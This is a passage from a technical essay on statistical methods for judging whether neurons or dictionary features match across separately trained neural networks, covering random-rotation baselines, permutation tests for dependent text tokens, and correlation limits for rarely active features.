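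The last row depends on the scale of the activations because neurons with larger activations contribute more to a mixture. Scale doesn't affect the correlation between two individual neurons. Gurnee and colleagues' formula applies R directly to the activations. Standardising each neuron before mixing would remove the effect of scale and make the last row match the first.

The baseline also includes sampling noise, because the same formula holds for covariances estimated from finite data. If unrelated, well-behaved neurons have an RMS correlation of 1/√n over n independent inputs, the best mixture scores about z/√n, which is the chance level from the normal approximation. For such neurons, excess correlation corrects for both noise and structural overlap.

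A random rotation underestimates chance similarity for units that rarely fire. In the earlier example of units that fire on 10 tokens out of a million, the best match was usually about 0.1, but the RMS correlation is only about 0.001 and the best random mixture scores about 0.004. Subtracting the random mixture's score from the best match leaves an excess of almost 0.1 that is entirely noise.

The derivation also shows that a neuron's scores can be consistent across seeds even if it has no counterpart in any other model. Gurnee and colleagues compared each neuron's highest and lowest best-match correlations across four models. The two differ by 0.049 on average, and by 0.105 among universal neurons, those with an excess above 0.5. If a neuron's RMS correlation were 0.05 in every layer of every model, its best match among 98,304 random mixtures would be about 0.21 each time, and the highest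 and lowest of four such scores would typically differ by only about 0.03. The wider gap among universal neurons makes sense if their scores depend on whether training produced one particular neuron.

### Privileged axes

Gurnee and colleagues describe their baseline as the correlation to expect when there is no privileged basis. A basis is a set of axes for describing a layer's activations, usually with one axis per neuron. It is privileged if something about the network makes those axes different from any other set. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) reuse the baseline and say its purpose is to eliminate any privileged basis.

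Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, explain the idea with a network of two linear layers, f(x) = W₂W₁x. If we rotate the first layer's output by a matrix O and undo the rotation in the second layer, the network still computes the same function, because W₂O⁻¹OW₁x = W₂W₁x. But every neuron in the middle now responds to something different, so it would be a mistake to attach meaning to a single neuron in such a network.

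A nonlinearity that acts on each neuron separately breaks this freedom. For example, the common function that sets negative values to zero turns two neurons' inputs of (1, −1) into outputs of (1, 0). Rotating these outputs by 45° gives about (0.71, 0.71), but rotating the inputs first gives about (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged. The order matters, so the next layer can't simply undo the rotation. MLP neurons in transformers have this kind of nonlinearity, which is why researchers generally treat their axes as privileged by construction.

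Brown and colleagues tested whether training could adapt to a rotation. They took a small image classifier with 92% accuracy, rotated one layer's values just before the nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained the layers after it. Accuracy fell significantly, and fell further when they rotated later layers. When they rotated and froze the layers one after another, the loss of accuracy was similar to that from leaving those layers at their random starting weights.

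Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, trained 180 image classifiers with an extra loss term that either rewarded or penalised alignment with the neurons of a reference network. For every layer, the networks trained towards alignment were more accurate. This fits the idea that some axes work better than others, but the alignment measure also responds to the layers' overall similarity, so the difference in accuracy may not be due to the axes alone.

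Even if two networks each depend on a privileged basis, the two bases might differ. Brown and colleagues paired the neurons of two separately trained image classifiers one to one and found that the average correlation hardly changed as they made the networks up to 32 times wider. At all but the narrowest widths, the correlation was lower than between two untrained networks. They concluded that the networks don't converge to a unique basis.

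The null hypothesis behind excess correlation is that individual neurons in the second network's layer are no closer to the target neuron in the first network than random directions in that layer are, however much information the layer contains about the target. Mixing the neurons preserves this information because a square matrix of normal random numbers is invertible with probability one, so a linear readout can recover from the mixtures whatever it could recover from the neurons. A clearly positive excess is evidence against this hypothesis. An excess near zero doesn't show that the second network lacks a privileged basis, since its axes may be special in ways unrelated to the target.

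### Sparse neurons and dense mixtures

One objection to comparing neurons with mixtures is that their activations are distributed differently. A mixture of thousands of neurons is active on essentially every token, and if no small group of neurons dominates it, its activations are roughly normally distributed. Many real neurons are silent most of the time and occasionally fire strongly. A normal variable can't correlate strongly with such a neuron, however much information the two share. If a neuron is simply on for 1% of tokens and off for the rest, the correlation can't exceed 0.27. If it is on for 0.1% of tokens, the limit is 0.11. The baseline for sparse neurons is therefore low regardless of what the second network has learned.

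The universal neurons are the sparse ones. Gurnee and colleagues looked at the distribution of each neuron's input to its nonlinearity. For neurons with an excess above 0.5, this input has very high skew and kurtosis, which means that it is usually negative but occasionally very positive. For the other neurons, the skew is typically about 0 and the kurtosis about 3, as in a normal distribution. Neurons that are active on almost every token mostly have a small excess.

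The usual reply is that a test of the neuron basis should detect this sparsity, because it arises when training aligns single neurons with particular features of the text. If rotating the layer makes the activations dense, it has destroyed that alignment. Gurnee and colleagues add a reason to expect sparse neurons to recur. If each network assigned unrelated features to neurons at random, two neurons would be far more likely to share one feature than the same combination of several, so neurons that recur across seeds should mostly respond to a single feature.

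I find the reply mostly convincing, but the derivation puts it more precisely.

 

The baseline depends on the activations only through c and S, so a sparse neuron and a dense one with the same covariances get the same baseline. Sparse neurons still tend to get lower baselines because they usually correlate substantially with only a few candidates, while a neuron that follows a broad property of the text correlates modestly with thousands. We would expect a few large correlations among many small ones if the two networks had similar axes.

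But that doesn't make the two neurons the same. Suppose a neuron in network A is on for all medical text, which makes up 1% of the tokens, and a neuron in network B is on only for cardiology, which makes up half of the medical text. Their correlation is 0.71. If A's neuron is unrelated to the other 4,095 neurons in B's layer, the baseline is about 0.04, and the excess of 0.67 easily passes the threshold. The rotation correctly shows that B's axes are not arbitrary with respect to A's neuron, but it can't distinguish a true counterpart from a different sparse neuron with an overlapping topic.

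### True rotations

Gurnee and colleagues call their matrix an approximate rotation. A true rotation preserves all lengths and angles, whereas a square matrix of normal random numbers this large typically stretches some directions thousands of times more than others. The stretching makes little difference to the best match, because correlation ignores the length of a mixture's weight vector. Apart from its length, a vector of independent normal weights has a uniformly random direction, like a single axis of a random rotation. The only difference is that the axes of a true rotation are exactly perpendicular, while the rows of the random matrix have cosines of around 0.016 with each other. Using a true rotation matters more for measures based on distances between inputs, because it leaves those distances exactly unchanged.

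Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, used true rotations to compare image classifiers. They illustrated the effect of rotation on the 64 first-layer filters of AlexNet, an early image classifier. Many of these filters are recognisable edge detectors in the network's own basis. Hardly any are after a random rotation, although the rotated filters span the same space.

For deeper layers, they rotated one network gradually by applying fractional powers Q^α of a random rotation Q, where α = 0 leaves the neurons unchanged and α = 1 applies the full rotation. At each step they measured the average correlation under soft matching, a pairing rule that spreads each unit's weight over one or more partners. The correlation fell steadily as α increased, in both early and late layers, whereas it would have stayed constant if the axes were arbitrary. This held for networks that differed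 only in their random seed, networks with different architectures, and networks trained on different image datasets. *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) also found consistent axes across networks with different architectures and learning objectives, and between networks and brains.

These results and those of Brown and colleagues can both be true, though they seem to conflict, because the two groups used different standards of comparison. Khosla and Williams found more agreement than a random rotation would give, while Brown and colleagues found much less than perfect agreement, and less than between untrained networks. With random weights, no neuron should have a particular counterpart, so a high correlation between untrained networks is probably structural overlap. A random rotation would be a natural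 way to check this.

A large amount of agreement can survive a rotation. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) ran the test on 12 language models from six families. They studied the residual stream, the running vector that each transformer layer reads from and adds to, and its equivalent in non-transformer models. They recorded activations on 627 sentences, used some of the sentences to match each coordinate of one model to its best partner in another, and computed the correlation between partners on the held-out sentences.

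The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own coordinates and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The difference of 0.021 was positive in all 12 comparisons, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.027. So the axes are not arbitrary, but more than 90% of the score does not depend on them. The scores come from held-out sentences, so the remaining 0.25 reflects structural overlap rather than the selection of the highest of many noisy correlations.

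De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that maximises the match, and the one they found scored well above the models' own coordinates for every model. They therefore call the axes "partially canonical". In a separate comparison of Pythia models across training, the advantage of the models' own coordinates grew from about 0.003 before training, too small to distinguish from zero, to about 0.014 at the end, so most of it is learned.

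An average advantage of 0.021 could mean that every coordinate does slightly better than chance, or that 4% of them exceed chance by 0.5 and the rest do no better than chance. Gurnee and colleagues count the neurons in the upper tail, while de Varda and colleagues average over all coordinates, so a match rate of a few percent and a very small average gap could describe the same network.

A small effect in the residual stream is unsurprising, because no nonlinearity acts on its coordinates one at a time. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that, in an idealised class of networks with this property, two networks can match exactly up to a linear map without any match between individual coordinates. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* notes that the coordinates still become somewhat privileged in practice, and attributes this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales the update to each weight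 separately.

### Dictionary features

The same baseline is easy to apply to SAE features but not very informative. A researcher would replace the second dictionary's feature activations with random mixtures of them, to test the null hypothesis that the features are no better than arbitrary combinations of features. This hypothesis is implausible from the start because SAE training selects directions with sparse activations, whereas a random mixture is active on nearly every token.

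The baseline would also be very low. If a dictionary of 24,576 standardised features contains one exact copy of the target and nothing else related to it, the best mixture scores about 0.025. Subtracting this baseline would hardly change a match rate. We want to know whether two features are more alike than sparse features would be without any correspondence, and we can't learn that from dense mixtures.

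A researcher could also rotate the second network's residual stream and train a new SAE on it. The new SAE could learn the same dictionary in rotated form, with the same activations on every token. Correlations between features would then hardly change, so this rotation gives no baseline for them.

Keeping the SAE fixed gives a different result. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) used an SAE from one Pythia-70m seed to encode the residual streams of both that seed and another, then compared each feature's activations on the two streams. Averaged over eight pairs of seeds, 0–8% of features had a correlation above 0.5, depending on the place in the network. Rotating the second stream to line up with the first raised that range to 15–51%. Separately trained residual streams therefore already differ by something close to a random rotation, and applying another one would change little. The fitted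 rotation is used here to reveal shared features rather than to estimate chance.

Rotation makes more sense for comparing the decoder directions of two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same network. A random rotation of one dictionary keeps the angles between its own features but removes their relation to the other dictionary. With 32,768 features in 768 dimensions, the best-match cosine after rotation would be about 0.15 or slightly less, in line with the formula for random directions. But the rotation also moves the whole dictionary out of any region where both sets of features are concentrated. The rotated baseline therefore leaves out the structural overlap that comes from sharing that region, which Gurnee and colleagues' mixtures preserve for neurons.

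## How should activations be shuffled when the input is running text?

A permutation null breaks the pairing of inputs between the two networks and leaves their units unchanged, whereas a random rotation keeps the pairing and mixes the second network's units. Breaking the pairing is simple when the inputs are separate images. It is harder with running text because neighbouring tokens have related activations. A careless shuffle destroys those relations along with the pairing, which makes the estimated chance level too low.

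### The permutation test

Take two networks, A and B, and a table of activations for each, with one row per input. To test the matches between their units, a researcher would:

1. Compute the similarity of each unit i in A to every candidate in B, and record the best match sᵢ.
2. Draw a random permutation of the rows and apply it to B's whole table, leaving A's table as it is.
3. Recompute every similarity and take the maximum again, which gives unit i a best match under the null.
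4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new permutations until each unit has K null scores, sᵢ⁽¹⁾ to sᵢ⁽ᴷ⁾.
5. Compute the p-value

pᵢ = (1 + number of null scores sᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ that are at least sᵢ) / (K + 1)

If the null is true, the real pairing is another random pairing, so the observed score is equally likely to take any rank among the K + 1 scores. Adding one to the numerator and denominator of the p-value includes the observed score in the count. The p-value can then never be zero, and under the null it is 0.05 or less at most 5% of the time.

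The easiest mistake is to skip the second maximum in step 3. If a researcher finds the best candidate for each unit and then shuffles only that pair, the test compares the highest of thousands of scores with a null distribution for one score. With 16,384 unrelated candidates, the winning pair would typically have a p-value of around 0.00006, and practically every unit would seem to have a significant match. Each shuffle also has to repeat any other choice that depends on the data, such as searching several layers or pairing units one to one. If the researcher reports a match rate, each shuffle should produce a match rate.

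Step 2 applies the same permutation to all of B's units so that units with similar activations remain similar after the shuffle. Shuffling each unit separately would make the units independent and overstate the effective number of comparisons.

### Calibrated comparisons of layers

This test extends a method that Gröger and colleagues developed for comparing whole layers. Their proof covers any statistic computed from the data, so it also holds for comparisons of single neurons or features. But they didn't apply the method to these units, so their experiments don't show how well it works for them.

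Gröger and colleagues wanted to remove two confounders, the effect of width described earlier and a similar effect of depth. Researchers seldom know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 layer pairs, and two 48-layer models have 2,304. They show that the expected maximum score over M unrelated pairs can exceed the average by up to a constant multiple of √(log M), whether or not the pairs are independent.

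Their remedy, which they call aggregation-aware calibration, applies the same permutation to every layer of the second model, recomputes the score for every pair of layers, and takes the maximum again. They note that for the maximum, this is the "maxT" procedure that Westfall and Young described in 1993. They extend it to other summaries, such as the average of the few highest scores.

They also turn the result into a score. Sort the observed value together with the K null values, and let τ be the one in position (1 − α)(K + 1), rounded up. With K = 500 and α = 0.05, that is the 476th of 501. Then

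calibrated score = max[(s − τ) / (s_max − τ), 0]

where s is the observed score and s_max is the highest possible one, usually 1. Anything at or below τ becomes zero, and a perfect score stays at 1. Excess correlation subtracts a typical chance score, whereas this formula subtracts one that chance rarely exceeds and then stretches what remains.

Gröger and colleagues first tested the method on synthetic data with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 dimensions. They used measures including linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which sums the squared covariances between the dimensions of two layers and divides by the geometric mean of the same sums within each layer. For unrelated layers, raw CKA rose with the ratio of dimensions to inputs, while the calibrated score stayed at zero. The false positive rate stayed at or below 5%, and detection rates rose quickly as the researchers added a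 shared signal. Raw maximum scores also rose as the number of unrelated layers per model increased from 2 to 128. This rise remained when the researchers calibrated each pair of layers separately and then took the maximum, but disappeared when they built the null distribution from maximum scores too.

They then re-examined the well-known result that language models and vision models grow more alike as they become more capable. They compared 12 language models with 17 vision models (204 pairs) on 1,024 images and their accompanying texts. Linear CKA's correlation with the language models' capability ranking was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after. They conclude that the trend largely disappears, which seems a little strong for a correlation of 0.45, but the correlation for a version of CKA with a built-in correction for sample size fell from 0.65 to −0.01. Nearest-neighbour overlap counts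 how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours in one model are also among its ten nearest in the other. Its correlation with capability barely changed, from 0.85 before calibration to 0.84 after. Its chance level for one pair of layers is 10/1,023, or about 1%, and does not depend on width, so calibration had less to remove.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, use the same calibration with 500 permutations and the same number of model pairs, but dispute the interpretation. Gröger and colleagues had concluded that models converge on local neighbourhoods but not on global structure. You and colleagues point out that CKA, unlike neighbour overlap, is global and also depends on numerical similarities rather than on which inputs are neighbours. They built a global measure that does not compare numerical similarities, by linking all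 the inputs into the tree with the smallest total length and counting the links that two models share. After calibration, this measure also rose with capability, and its rank correlation with neighbour overlap across the 204 pairs was 0.968. Both trends weakened when shared links also had to have similar lengths.

### Why tokens are not exchangeable

The p-value is valid if the rows are exchangeable, meaning that under the null every pairing of A's rows with B's rows is equally likely. Rows drawn independently from the same source are exchangeable. *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series* (2020) notes that a permutation test of whether a series consists of such draws has exactly the intended error rate, whatever statistic it uses. The data of Gröger and colleagues come close to independent draws because each text contributes a single row, averaged over its tokens.

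Tokens from the same passage are not independent. A passage about cardiology supplies hundreds of tokens about cardiology, and a unit that follows the topic may stay active for most of them. If two unrelated units are each active in a few passages and happen to share one, that single coincidence makes them agree on hundreds of tokens. Shuffling the tokens scatters one unit's activations over the whole corpus, where the same agreement would require hundreds of separate coincidences. The real correlation therefore looks far too high to be due to chance, even though it came from one shared passage.

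In 1926 Udny Yule gave the name "nonsense correlations" to high correlations between unrelated series that change slowly over time. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (Zhu and Xie, 2026) shows that an ordinary permutation test handles such series badly. A random walk is a running total of random steps, so each value contains all the steps before it. Zhu and Xie simulated pairs of independent walks and measured their distance correlation, which for independent draws tends to zero exactly when two variables are unrelated. Its average stayed near 0.50 whether the walks had 50 steps or 5,000. For the steps themselves, which are independent draws, the average fell from 0.24 to 0.025 over the same increase in length.

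A permutation test at the 5% level wrongly classed 94% of the 300 pairs of independent walks as related at 100 steps, and all of them at 500 and 2,000 steps. When applied to the steps instead of the walks, the test made this error in about 5% of cases, as it should. Zhu and Xie prove that the error rate for walks tends to 100% as they get longer, so more data makes the test worse.

Activations on a text corpus are less extreme than a random walk, which can drift indefinitely, because the corpus starts afresh with each document and more documents therefore add independent information. A closer parallel is Meijer (2021), *Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price*, which compared the firing rates of about 40,000 neurons in 58 mice with the price of Bitcoin at the time. A standard test found a significant correlation for 70.5% of the neurons. Shuffling the time points of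 the price series still left 41.5% significant. When Meijer instead compared each neuron with intact stretches of the price series from other dates, 5.6% were significant, close to the 5% expected by chance. Filtering out the slow trends in the price also removed most of the false correlations.

The same problem can affect interpretability research. The guide *statistical suggestions for mech interp research and beyond* lists independent observations among the assumptions behind significance tests. Tokens in running text are not independent, so it is more useful to ask how strongly they depend on each other.

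### Effective sample size

Let a(t) and b(t) be the activations of two unrelated units at token t, each standardised to mean zero and variance one. Their correlation over N tokens is the average of the products a(t)b(t). The variance of that average is

(1/N²) Σₛ Σₜ ρ_A(s − t) ρ_B(s − t)

where ρ_A(k) is the correlation between the first unit's activations k tokens apart, and ρ_B(k) is the same for the second unit. Each ρ averages over the corpus, so it is assumed not to depend on where in the text the tokens are. For independent tokens, only the N terms with s = t remain, and the variance is 1/N. Otherwise, it equals the variance from a smaller number of independent tokens, the effective sample size:

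n_eff = N / [1 + 2 Σₖ (1 − k/N) ρ_A(k) ρ_B(k)]

with k running from 1 to N − 1. The two autocorrelations appear only as a product. If either unit changes independently from one token to the next, the sum is zero and all N tokens count, however slowly the other unit changes. Dependence causes trouble when both units are slow.

For a corpus of equal passages, a simpler version is often good enough. Suppose each passage has m tokens, separate passages are independent, and any two activations of a unit within a passage have the same correlation, ρ_A for one unit and ρ_B for the other. Then

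n_eff = N / [1 + (m − 1) ρ_A ρ_B]

The table gives the chance level for 22,500 tokens (150 passages of 150 tokens each) and 16,384 candidates per unit. In this example, the target and candidates all have the same within-passage correlation, and the chance level comes from the independent-sample formula with n_eff in place of n.

| Correlation within a passage | Effective sample size | Chance-level best match |
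|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22,500 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 9,000 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 1,560 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 590 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 150 | 0.31 |

The best of 16,384 unrelated candidates has a correlation of about 0.03 if the tokens are independent and about 0.31 if each passage counts only once. The 95% cutoff τ for a single unit is about 0.03 in the top row and 0.36 in the bottom row, so an observed best match of 0.40 would have a calibrated score of 0.38 with the first cutoff and 0.06 with the second.

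No single row of the table is right for a whole network, because n_eff depends on the pair. A unit that fires on one particular word may have little persistence, while a unit that follows the topic or language of the text may have a great deal. Taking the maximum then favours the noisiest comparisons. Suppose the target and a tenth of the 16,384 candidates are constant within each passage, while the other candidates vary independently from token to token. By chance, the best match is about 0.26 among the candidates that are constant within passages and about 0.03 among the others. Using an average n_eff for the whole pool would hide this difference. Shuffling in a way that keeps the persistence is usually safer than correcting for it afterwards.

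### Ways to shuffle text

The six schemes in the table below all preserve the similarities among B's own units. They differ in how much of the text's structure they keep, so they test different null hypotheses.

| What the researcher does to B | What survives | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffles all tokens | Each unit's overall distribution | A and B are unrelated, and tokens are exchangeable |
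| Shuffles tokens within each document | Each unit's average in each document | Within a document, A and B are unrelated and tokens are exchangeable |
| Shifts the whole stream circularly | The order of the tokens, except at the wrap | A and B are unrelated, and a shifted stream is as probable as the original |
| Permutes whole documents | Order and position within each document | A and B are unrelated apart from position, and documents are exchangeable |
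| Feeds B different text | Order and position within each document | The same, with new documents from the same source |
| Shuffles tokens of the same type, or at the same position | Each unit's average for each type or position | Given the type or position, A and B are unrelated and tokens are exchangeable |

**Shuffling within groups.** When a researcher shuffles tokens only within groups, such as documents or token types, part of the original correlation stays in the null. For standardised activations, the expected correlation of a pair after the shuffle is

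Σ_g w_g ā_g b̄_g

where w_g is the share of tokens in group g, and ā_g and b̄_g are the two units' average activations there. Shuffling all tokens is the case with only one group, whose averages are both zero. With documents as groups, everything that the units share at the level of whole documents survives.

In the earlier example, one unit is on for all medical text and another is on only for cardiology. If each document has only one topic, shuffling within documents leaves their correlation at exactly 0.71, so the test gives no evidence of a match. That is the right result when testing whether the units agree on individual tokens beyond their shared topics, but this shuffle is the wrong test of whether they are related at all.

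Grouping by token type works the same way. Two units that fire on every occurrence of one word and no other keep a perfect correlation after the shuffle. A significant result therefore points to something shared beyond the current token, such as sensitivity to context. This test has little power for rare tokens, because a token that appears only once has nothing to swap with. Like grouping by position, it also breaks up documents, so unrelated units whose activations change slowly can still produce false positives. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted permutations for clustered data, either within blocks or of whole blocks, but on text these two options test different hypotheses.

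A circular shift moves every activation of B along by the same number of tokens and moves the overflow from the end back to the start. *False positive control in time series coincidence detection* (2025) describes time shifts as a special case of permutation tests that preserves temporal dependence. *Tablet-Camera Iris Landmarks and EEG/PPG-Derived Arousal Indices During Naturalistic Reading* explains that this preservation is exact only if we treat the end of the series as continuing into its beginning, and that a slow drift creates a jump where the two meet.

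Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, found that in simulated recordings with slow drifts, circular shifts, which create this jump, produced many more false positives than a linear shift, which discards the ends of the recording instead of wrapping them around. A corpus of thousands of short documents already has a jump at every document boundary, so one more has little effect, but the objection fully applies to a single long document.

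In text, a circular shift pairs each passage in A with parts of two passages in B, unless the shift is a whole number of passages. If passages are equally long and units are constant within each one, this mixing reduces the variance of the null correlations by a third, averaged over all possible offsets, so the estimated chance level is about 18% too low. Shifting by whole passages avoids this and also keeps positions aligned.

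For a linear shift, a researcher compares the middle of one series with the matching stretch of the other, then with stretches up to N steps earlier or later. Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, proves that if the series are independent and the shifted one is stationary (its statistical behaviour doesn't depend on absolute time), the unshifted score is among the top m with probability at most m/(N + 1). With N = 19, the unshifted score must exceed all 38 shifted scores to be significant at the 5% level. The proof holds for any measure of association, so the score could be the maximum over all candidates. But a language model's activations are not strictly stationary if they depend on position in the context.

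Permuting whole documents keeps all the dependence between tokens in the same document. Its counterpart in neuroscience is session permutation, in which a researcher pairs the neural activity from one recording session with the behaviour from another. In Harris's simulations, session permutation gave the correct rate of false positives. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* uses this method because it does not assume that trials or cells are independent, but had to cut all its sessions to the same length. Passages of text must also be cut to the same length. For experiments on continuous speech, perhaps the closest parallel to running text, *Linear Modeling of Neurophysiological Responses to Speech and Other Continuous Stimuli* recommends re-pairing whole trials, or using circular shifts if there are too few trials.

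If every passage starts at the beginning of the context, permuting passages pairs each token with another at the same position. Two units that respond only to position will then still match under the null, so their similarity will not exceed chance. With a full token shuffle, it would. Which shuffle is better depends on whether the researcher regards position neurons, which Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2, as a shared feature or a nuisance.

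The documents must be exchangeable. Documents sampled at random from a large corpus are exchangeable even if the corpus mixes languages and genres, because each is drawn from the same mixture. Several chapters of one book are not, so they should be kept together as one block in the shuffle.

Running B on new documents from the same source tests nearly the same hypothesis. Of Harris's methods, this most resembles the pseudosession, in which the experimenter generates new behavioural sequences from the distribution that produced the real one. Harris found pseudosessions the most reliable of the methods he compared, but they are usually impossible in neuroscience because the animal controls its own behaviour. With language models, the researcher chooses the text and can always sample more, though each null score requires an extra run of B.

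For most comparisons of units, permuting whole passages is a sensible default. It doesn't require storing every activation, because the researcher can run A on one passage and B on another of equal length, updating the same running sums that give the real correlations. Shuffling within documents or token types is worth doing only after that, to find out what kind of signal a significant match depends on. Gröger and colleagues found that their cutoffs were stable from about 50 permutations, and recommend at least 200.

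### Permutation and rotation

Even a correct shuffle doesn't measure how specific a match is to the two units being compared. On 100 million tokens, the chance level under a permutation null is close to zero, even after a generous allowance for dependence between tokens. Almost any signal that two networks share will produce correlations above that level, because both process the same text.

In the earlier example, all 4,096 neurons in a layer have a correlation of 0.1 with the target. A best match of 0.1 is highly significant against a permutation null, but it is below the 0.33 that the best random mixture reaches under a random rotation. Both results are correct, since the match passes the permutation test because the layer contains information about the target, and fails the rotation test because no single neuron stands out.

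Published results show the same gap. In the comparison by Gröger and colleagues, all 204 pairs of vision and language models had significant similarity, most with the smallest p-value that 500 permutations allow. This was also true for CKA, even though its trend with capability had mostly disappeared. In the study by de Varda and colleagues, a random rotation barely lowered the average correlation between matched coordinates, but shuffling the held-out sentences would have brought its expected value to zero.

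Permutation is more reliable than random rotation when noise is concentrated in a few candidates. In the example where a tenth of the candidates are as slow as the target, permuting passages gives the correct chance level of about 0.26. A random rotation gives about 0.10, because each mixture combines the slow candidates with nine times as many fast ones. An unrelated unit with a best match of 0.26 would therefore have an excess correlation of 0.16 over the rotation baseline. With few passages, a match should exceed both baselines before it counts as evidence that two particular units correspond.

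## How far can a correlation between two rarely active features be trusted?

Most dictionary features are zero on nearly every token. In the GPT-2 dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues, 64 of the 16,384 features are active on each token, so the average feature is active on 0.39% of tokens. A correlation between two such features is calculated over the whole corpus, but the tokens where neither is active contribute almost nothing. The result depends on the few tokens where both are active, so the normal approximation often fails.

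### Counting coincidences

Suppose a feature is simply on or off at each token. If A fires on k of N tokens, B fires on l of them, and both fire on m, their correlation is

r = (m − kl/N) / √[k(1 − k/N) × l(1 − l/N)]

For rare features this is close to m/√(kl), or m/k if the two fire equally often. If the features are unrelated and tokens are independent, B's l firings fall at random among the N tokens, and the number that land on A's tokens follows the hypergeometric distribution:

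P(m) = C(k, m) × C(N − k, l − m) / C(N, l)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The average of m is kl/N.

The table applies this to the 22,500 tokens and 16,384 candidates from the effective sample size example above. The target and all candidates fire equally often, and "typical" means the median.

| Firings per feature | Average tokens shared with one candidate | Tokens shared with the best candidate (typical) | Best-match correlation (typical) | Chance that the best candidate shares more |
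|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00004 | 1 | 1.00 | none |
| 3 | 0.0004 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.06% |
| 10 | 0.004 | 1 | 0.10 | 12% |
| 30 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.065 | 13% |
| 100 | 0.44 | 5 | 0.046 | 9% |
| 300 | 4 | 14 | 0.034 | 20% |

The normal formula gives 0.026 in every row. When each feature fires once, an average of about 0.73 candidates fire on the same token as the target, so a perfect correlation occurs by chance 52% of the time. With three firings each, at least one candidate shares a token with the target 99.9% of the time. Even at 300 firings, the chance level is about 30% above the formula's value. The formula becomes accurate only when unrelated features share many tokens on average. In this corpus, they share an average of one token when each fires 150 times.

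The first row is a worst case because it assumes that every candidate fires once. If only a tenth of them do and the rest fire often, the chance of a perfect match drops to 7%. A candidate that fires once also can't match a common feature well, since its correlation with a target that fires 100 times is at most 0.1. If tokens are independent, nearly all chance correlations above 0.7 therefore involve a feature that fired only once, and dropping those features would remove most of these chance matches.

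### Clusters and spikes

In running text, however, firings cluster, so a much larger count is needed. Suppose every feature fires on 30 tokens, as in the fourth row, but all in one unbroken run within one of the 150 passages. A run of 30 can start at 121 places in a 150-token passage, so there are 18,150 possible runs in the corpus. An unrelated candidate has one chance in 18,150 of firing on exactly the target's run. With 16,384 candidates, the target has a perfect match 59% of the time, so thirty firings in one run are no better as evidence than a single firing.

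Milder clustering also raises the chance level. If the 30 firings are scattered at random within a single passage, about 109 candidates fire in the same passage as the target, and the best of them typically shares 11 tokens with it. The chance level is then 0.37 instead of 0.065. A feature for one fragment of a surname could easily behave like this, because a document about that person repeats the name. Such features are common among those that seldom reappear across seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues found the word "substring" in 38.9% of the automatic explanations for their least reproducible features, against 11.3% for the most reproducible.

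Uneven activation strength also reduces the useful count. If each feature fires on 30 scattered tokens, once with strength 10 and 29 times with strength 1, the strong firing supplies 100 of the 129 units of squared activation. Two features whose strong firings happen to fall on the same token then have a correlation of at least 0.78. The target has such a candidate 52% of the time, the same as if every feature had fired only once.

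### Unequal firing rates

So far the danger has been a high correlation between unrelated features. But a real relation can also produce a low one. If A fires at rate p and B at a lower rate q, with neither above one half, the correlation is highest when B fires only where A does. Then m equals B's whole count, and the formula gives

r_max = √[q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q))] ≈ √(q/p)

Geneticists meet the same limit when they correlate two genetic variants across people. *Windfalls and pitfalls* (Edge, Gorroochurn and Rosenberg, 2013) gives an example in which one pair of variants has a squared correlation of 1/40 and another has 1/4. Given how common each variant is, the highest possible value is 1/25 for the first pair and 1/2 for the second. The first pair is therefore closer to its maximum, even though its squared correlation is only a tenth of the second pair's.

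The main consequence for dictionary features concerns feature splitting, where one dictionary has a single feature for something that another dictionary divides among several narrower ones. If the second dictionary splits a feature into four equal parts that never overlap, the original can't correlate above about 0.5 with any one part, though it would match their sum perfectly. A cutoff of 0.7 excludes every pair in which one feature fires less than about half as often as the other, so the original counts as unmatched even though the second dictionary represents it completely.

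The ceiling of √(q/p) applies only to on/off activations. For graded activations, the ceiling is roughly the square root of the share of A's total squared activation that falls on tokens where B fires. If A fires twice as strongly on one of the four parts as on the others, that part holds 4/7 of the total squared activation, and the ceiling for that part rises to 0.76.

### Disagreement about strength

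Two features can fire on exactly the same tokens and still have a modest correlation. If their strengths vary independently when active, their correlation is about 1/(1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation of each feature's strength when active, divided by its mean. The correlation is about 0.70 when c is 0.65 and 0.5 when c is 1.

Weak firings cause a further loss because an SAE may miss them altogether. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, so they could check each learned feature against the true firings. When they made firing strengths more variable, every type of SAE recovered the features' directions better but detected their firings less accurately, because weak firings became hard to distinguish from interference between features.

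The best SAEs in their standard test had an average F1 score of about 0.88. F1 combines precision (the share of an SAE feature's firings that are correct) with recall (the share of true firings that it catches). If two SAEs each had precision and recall of 0.88 for the same true feature, and made their errors independently, the correlation between their versions of it would be only about 0.77. The errors are probably not independent, since both SAEs are given the same activations, so the actual correlation should be higher.

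A small sample also adds random error. Suppose A and its true counterpart fire equally often and share 80% of their firings, so their correlation over unlimited text is 0.8. In a sample where A fires five times, the measured correlation falls below 0.7 about 22% of the time. With 100 firings, it almost never falls that low, if tokens are independent.

### Firing rates in trained dictionaries

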